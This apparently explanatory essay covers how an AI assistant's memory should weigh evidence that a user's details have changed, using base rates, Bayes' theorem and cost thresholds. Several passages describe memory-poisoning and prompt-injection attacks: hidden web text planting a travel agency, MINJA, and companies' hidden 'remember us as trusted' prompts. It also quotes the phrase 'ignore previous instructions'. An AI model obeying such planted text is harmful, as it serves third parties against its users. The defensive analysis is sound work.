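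Hossain and colleagues let users see, change or delete any belief in CAPTURE's ledger. Their software also will not store beliefs about protected attributes, the kind of personal characteristics that discrimination law covers.

A list of entries doesn't show which of them the assistant is using. *Operative Contexts* describes a failure in which an agent acts on the wrong information and the user can't see that it is. Ana's list might correctly give her home as Bristol while a saved delivery routine still contains the Leeds address. She would be more likely to notice if the assistant showed her the beliefs behind an action when it asked her to approve it, for example by putting the address next to the order button.

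Correcting an entry and deleting it should have different effects. If Ana corrects "lives in Leeds" to "lives in Bristol", the assistant still needs to know whether she has moved or never lived in Leeds, so the editing screen should ask. If she deletes the entry, the assistant may infer it again from her old conversations unless it keeps a record of the deletion. But someone who deletes a belief about their health may not want even that record to remain. The assistant could delete the old conversations too, but it would then lose whatever else they contained.

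Ana's edits deserve more weight on some subjects than on others. If she deletes "prefers short answers", that settles the matter. If she deletes "orders takeaways most Fridays", her order history still shows that she does, but she may reasonably want the assistant to stop mentioning it. The assistant can comply without believing that her habits have changed.

An editing screen also gives an intruder a quick way to rewrite the store, since the assistant will trust whatever someone enters there. A log of edits with a way to undo them would limit the damage, and so would a notice to another of Ana's devices whenever someone changes an entry that controls payments or deliveries.

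## How base rates and stakes change the right rule

Ana's assistant will sometimes have to act before she can answer a question. It then has to estimate how likely it is that she has moved to Bristol, and decide whether that is likely enough to act on. The estimate depends on *base rates*, meaning how often people move and how often false statements about them turn up, and the threshold for acting depends on the stakes.

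### The same sentence in two places

Suppose Ana once confirmed that she lives in Leeds, and there is a 2% chance that she has moved since. If she has moved, there is a 50% chance that she would say so in the chat. If she hasn't, there is a 0.6% chance that a sentence about her move will appear there anyway, perhaps as a joke or in text she pasted. When the sentence appears, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that she has moved:

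0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.006) = 63%

For a sentence on a web page, the inputs are 1% and 0.5% instead of 50% and 0.6%. All these inputs are illustrative. The table shows what they imply for 10,000 users like Ana.

| | Chat | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Users who have moved | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, users for whom the sentence appears | 100 | 2 |
| Users who have not moved | 9,800 | 9,800 |
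| Of these, users for whom the sentence appears | 59 | 49 |
| **Probability of a move, given the sentence** | **63%** | **4%** |

False sentences are about equally common in both places, but the web page is weaker evidence because true reports of a private person's move seldom appear on web pages. A channel can therefore deserve little weight even if it carries few false sentences.

An assistant that ignored the 2% would be far too confident. The sentence is 83 times as likely to appear in the chat if Ana has moved as if she hasn't, so an assistant that started from even odds would think a move was 99% likely. The result also depends heavily on the 0.6%, the hardest input to measure. If it were 0.1%, the probability of a move would be 91%, and if it were 2%, the probability would be 34%.

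The 0.6% includes both innocent causes and tampering. If jokes, fiction and the like account for 0.5 percentage points and planted text for 0.1, then after reading the sentence the assistant should put the chance of a move at 63%, an innocent falsehood at 31% and a planted one at 6%.

### How often people move and change jobs

A starting probability like the 2% can be estimated from official surveys, which record how long people have lived in their homes. If a user last confirmed their address two years ago, the share of people who have lived in their home for less than two years is a reasonable starting probability that the user has moved. The table adds up the figures in the Chartered Institute of Housing's *Length of residence by tenure in UK, 2023/24*, which uses data from a government survey.

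| Time since the user confirmed the address | Outright owners who have moved | All households | Private renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 2 years | 5% | 14% | 36% |
| 3 years | 8% | 23% | 50% |
| 5 years | 12% | 33% | 66% |
| 10 years | 25% | 52% | 85% |

A probability of 2% therefore fits an outright owner after a year, a typical household after about four months, and a private renter after about six weeks. Figures for England alone are similar. *Housing history and future housing* (2025), a chapter of the English Housing Survey, reports that about 1.8 million households moved in the 12 months before the 2024–25 survey. That is roughly 7% of all households, based on the size of the rented sector in *Profile of households and dwellings*. These surveys count every change of home, even one to the next street, so they overstate how often people change city.

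If Ana rents privately and last confirmed her address three years ago, the probability that she has moved starts at 50%, and the web page that raised it to 4% in the earlier case now raises it to 67%. But if she has been chatting with the assistant all that time without mentioning a move, that is evidence that she hasn't moved. Someone who had moved would have a 50% chance of mentioning it, so her silence lowers the starting probability to about 33%, and the same web page then raises it only to 50%.

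An assistant can also use these rates to decide how quickly to lose confidence in an old address. CAPTURE, from Hossain and colleagues, halves its confidence in an unconfirmed stable belief every 69 days, which is much too fast for a home address. The chance that an address is still right takes about three years to halve for private renters and nearly ten years for all households.

Job changes are harder to count. Indeed Hiring Lab cites official figures showing that about 2.9 million people in the UK changed jobs in 2025, or about 8% of the 34.62 million people in work reported by the House of Commons Library. But Business Quarter's *ONS data reveals declining UK job mobility* (2026) reports that 3.5% of employment relationships ended in February 2026, which would come to about 42% over a year at that rate. The two figures measure different things. Someone who leaves three temporary jobs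 ends three employment relationships, and someone who retires ends one without changing jobs. To judge whether "Ana works at the library" is still true, the assistant needs the chance that this job has ended, whatever Ana did next.

An average for all workers may also fit Ana badly. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 22% of American employees had been with their employer for a year or less in January 2024, but the share was 70% among 16- to 19-year-olds and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Age also affects moving. The US Census Bureau's *Overall Mover Rate Remains at an All-time Low* (2017) found that 61.2% of Americans aged 25 to 29 had moved within five years. These rates also change over time. Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025) reports that 11% of Americans changed residence in 2024, compared with about 20% a year in the 1960s. The assistant can improve on all of these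 figures with what it knows about Ana. For example, if she has moved every summer since she left university, her own record is a better guide than her age group's.

Statistics offices don't count changes of taste. The nearest figure is from HorizonBench, which found that 17.5% of planned life events changed people's related preferences.

### How often tampering happens outside the laboratory

Most reports of planted memories describe demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not how often anyone attempts it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a scenario that the security company Forcepoint constructed. In it, an assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names a travel agency as the official provider for emergencies, and recommends that agency a month later when the user's flight is cancelled. The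 article also describes MINJA, an attack that researchers presented at a 2025 conference. Under idealised conditions, it planted records in memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) reports on another demonstration, GhostWriter.

Microsoft's security team (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to make an assistant remember something favourable about the company, usually that it was a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields such as finance, health and law. They had typically put the prompt behind a button for summarising a page, so a user who clicked it sent their own assistant a prompt they had not written.

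The prompt therefore arrives through the user's own channel, as pasted text does, and an assistant whose rule is to trust that channel would accept it. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It doesn't report how many links it examined, so we can't calculate a rate from its figures. The prompts concerned which companies to trust rather than where the user lives, but they still count as tampering here because the assistant ends up treating a company's wishes as the user's preferences.

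A scan of the public web gives a rate, but for a broader kind of attack. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. Site owners wrote many of these instructions to confuse or deter automated visitors. After adding two other sources, the researchers had roughly 15,300 instructions, of which about 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. The 13 models they tested followed the instructions at most 8% of the time.

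That scan looked for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would miss a page that simply states a false address for Ana. It also shows how rarity causes problems for a detector, since fewer than half of its matches were real instructions to an AI system and the researchers had to check and discard the rest. Google had the same difficulty with a similar scan, because many early matches came from articles about this type of attack. According to SecurityWeek, the instructions Google confirmed included pranks and search-engine promotion as well as some malicious attacks.

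None of this shows how often people plant false statements about a particular person's life. The rate of 8 in a million isn't a usable estimate, because hardly any web pages mention Ana. The assistant needs to know what share of the statements that contradict its beliefs about her are planted, and that could be much higher.

The rate of tampering is also less stable than the rate of moving, because attackers will use a channel more once they learn that assistants trust it. They also choose targets that are worth the effort, so a planted address is more likely where it controls a delivery or a payment than where it only sets the city for Ana's weather forecast. The assistant should therefore assume a higher rate of false statements for the beliefs that matter most.

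### What a benchmark's mix of claims hides

In Hossain and colleagues' test of CAPTURE, 59% of the contradicting claims were planted. The share in ordinary use is probably far lower. If CAPTURE still admitted 18.8% of planted claims and 88.2% of genuine changes, a different mix would change what its decisions mean:

| Share of contradicting claims that are planted | Planted share of the claims CAPTURE admits | Genuine share of the claims it keeps out |
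|---|---|---|
| 59%, as in the test | 24% | 9% |
| 10% | 2% | 57% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 94% |

Nearly all the claims that CAPTURE kept out in the test were attacks, but if only 1% of contradicting claims were planted, nearly all those it kept out would be true statements from users.

The mix also affects which rule makes fewer mistakes. Among 10,000 contradicting claims, 100 of them planted, the recency rule and CAPTURE would make these errors if they performed as they did in the test:

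| Rule | Planted claims admitted | Genuine changes kept out | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 69 | 614 | 683 |
| CAPTURE | 19 | 1,168 | 1,187 |

The recency rule makes fewer errors when less than about 10% of the claims are planted, but CAPTURE may still be the better rule because the two kinds of error may do different amounts of harm. With 1% planted, CAPTURE prevents 50 false acceptances but causes 554 more false rejections. It is still worth using if believing a planted claim is at least 11 times as bad as missing a genuine change. Believing a planted claim could easily be that bad if it concerns Ana's bank details, but probably not if it concerns her taste in music.

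### When a claim is likely enough

The costs of the two errors determine how probable a claim must be before the assistant acts on it. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *A* the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, because it does harm only if the claim is false. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is better when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *R*, which is the same as:

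*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The table applies the formula to four things the assistant might do with the sentence about Bristol. The values for the harm each error does are again invented.

| Action | *A* | *R* | Threshold | Chat sentence (63%) | Web page (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add flood warnings for Bristol | 1 | 49 | 2% | Act on it | Act on it |
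| Show Bristol's weather | 1 | 1 | 50% | Act on it | Do not |
| Send a birthday card to Bristol | 3 | 1 | 75% | Do not | Do not |
| Redirect Ana's medicine to Bristol | 19 | 1 | 95% | Do not | Do not |

A sentence in the chat is therefore enough evidence for a weather forecast but not for redirecting medicine. The web page is weak evidence, but it still justifies adding flood warnings, because an unnecessary warning does little harm and a missed one could do a lot.

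The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. The figure for medicine assumes that *R* is small because the pharmacy can hold the order for a day while the assistant checks the address. If Ana's tablets run out tomorrow and nobody can reach her, sending them to a home she has left may be as harmful as sending them to a false address. The threshold then falls to 50%, although the stakes have risen. High stakes on both sides mostly make it more worthwhile to ask her first.

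The formula also shows how strong the evidence has to be. The sentence must be more likely under a move than otherwise by a factor of at least:

(*A* / *R*) × (1 − starting probability) / starting probability

With a starting probability of 2%, the weather needs a factor of 49 and the medicine needs 931. The chat sentence has a factor of 83, which is enough for the weather but not for the medicine. But if Ana rents privately and last confirmed her address two years ago, the starting probability is 36%, and the medicine needs a factor of only 34. One remark in the chat would then be enough, which is reasonable if she wrote it but also gives a thief a reason to wait until her address has gone unconfirmed for that long. A developer can guard against this by having the assistant confirm the addresses used for valuable deliveries more often, so that the starting probability never rises that far.

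### Believing something and accepting it for a purpose

An assistant can consistently treat Bristol as Ana's home in a weather forecast and Leeds as her home on a pharmacy order, because it can accept different premises for different tasks. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes accepting something from believing it. In Cohen's account, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, which a person can't simply choose. Acceptance is a policy of using something as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context. People can choose what to accept, including things they don't believe. A lawyer may take a client's innocence as a premise in preparing the defence while privately doubting it.

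The distinction helps in designing an assistant's memory store, even if the store involves no feelings. The store can hold a single belief, that Ana has probably moved, with a probability of 63% and the evidence for it. Each action then has its own standard for accepting the claim as a premise. The assistant can use Bristol for the weather forecast but not for the pharmacy order, and the probability stays at 63% in both cases. Limits on what a memory may authorise, such as those in Louck's system, are a coarser version of this, in which the memory's source determines the standard.

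In 1956, Richard Jeffrey disputed the claim that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. A doctor deciding whether to give a vaccine to a child needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet giving the same vaccine to a monkey. No single verdict suits both, so Jeffrey thought that scientists should report a probability and leave the decision to whoever uses it. For the same reason, an assistant shouldn't accept or reject "Ana lives in Bristol" when it stores the sentence. If its write step records anything over 50% likely as plain fact, the assistant will see no sign of the 37% chance that the sentence is false when it later handles the pharmacy order.

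Keeping probabilities has its own drawbacks. A language model that reads "63%" beside a memory may ignore it, as several models did with "reportedly" in Kwon's tests, so software outside the model would have to compare the number with the threshold. The number also comes from inputs that nobody has measured well. A developer could instead use a few broad levels, such as "good enough for suggestions" and "good enough for deliveries", which imply less precision and are easier to check.

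### The objection that small uses add up

The harm from a low standard for unimportant actions can add up, because many of them may rely on the same belief. An assistant may use a belief about where Ana lives hundreds of times, in forecasts, restaurant suggestions and train searches. If that belief is false, all of these will be wrong.

Adding up the uses raises the value of finding out which city is right, but doesn't by itself change which one the assistant should choose. Suppose it makes 200 such suggestions and each wrong one counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 74 for Bristol and 126 for Leeds, so Bristol is still the better guess. If interrupting Ana counts as a loss of 5, an assistant that weighs each action separately would never ask her, because the expected loss from one forecast is only 0.37, even though asking is clearly worthwhile over all 200 suggestions.

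Even small uses of a provisional belief can produce false evidence for it. If the assistant books a restaurant in Bristol because it has provisionally accepted that Ana lives there, the confirmation email will mention Bristol, and the assistant may later count that email as a sign that she has moved. It should record that the booking came from its own assumption. It also shouldn't treat her failure to object as confirmation, since she may not have noticed.

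The objection is most serious for the kind of tampering that Microsoft found. A company that wants assistants to recommend it gains a little from each of thousands of slanted answers, and no single answer harms its user enough to justify a high standard. The formula can still work here if the developer estimates both losses over all the uses of a memory. An assistant that refuses to store a website as a trusted source loses very little, because it can still find the site when it is relevant. If it stores a planted entry, every later answer on the subject may be biased. If the loss per answer is, say, 0.05 for a false acceptance and 0.005 for a false rejection, the threshold is 91%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two losses and not on their size.

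A memory that the assistant accepted for minor purposes may later come up in an important decision. Microsoft gives the example of a small business owner who asks whether to invest the company's reserves in cryptocurrency, after a planted memory has told the assistant that a particular trading platform is the best choice for investments. The assistant would have had no reason to expect that question when it stored the memory, so it has to compare the evidence with the stakes again each time it uses the memory.
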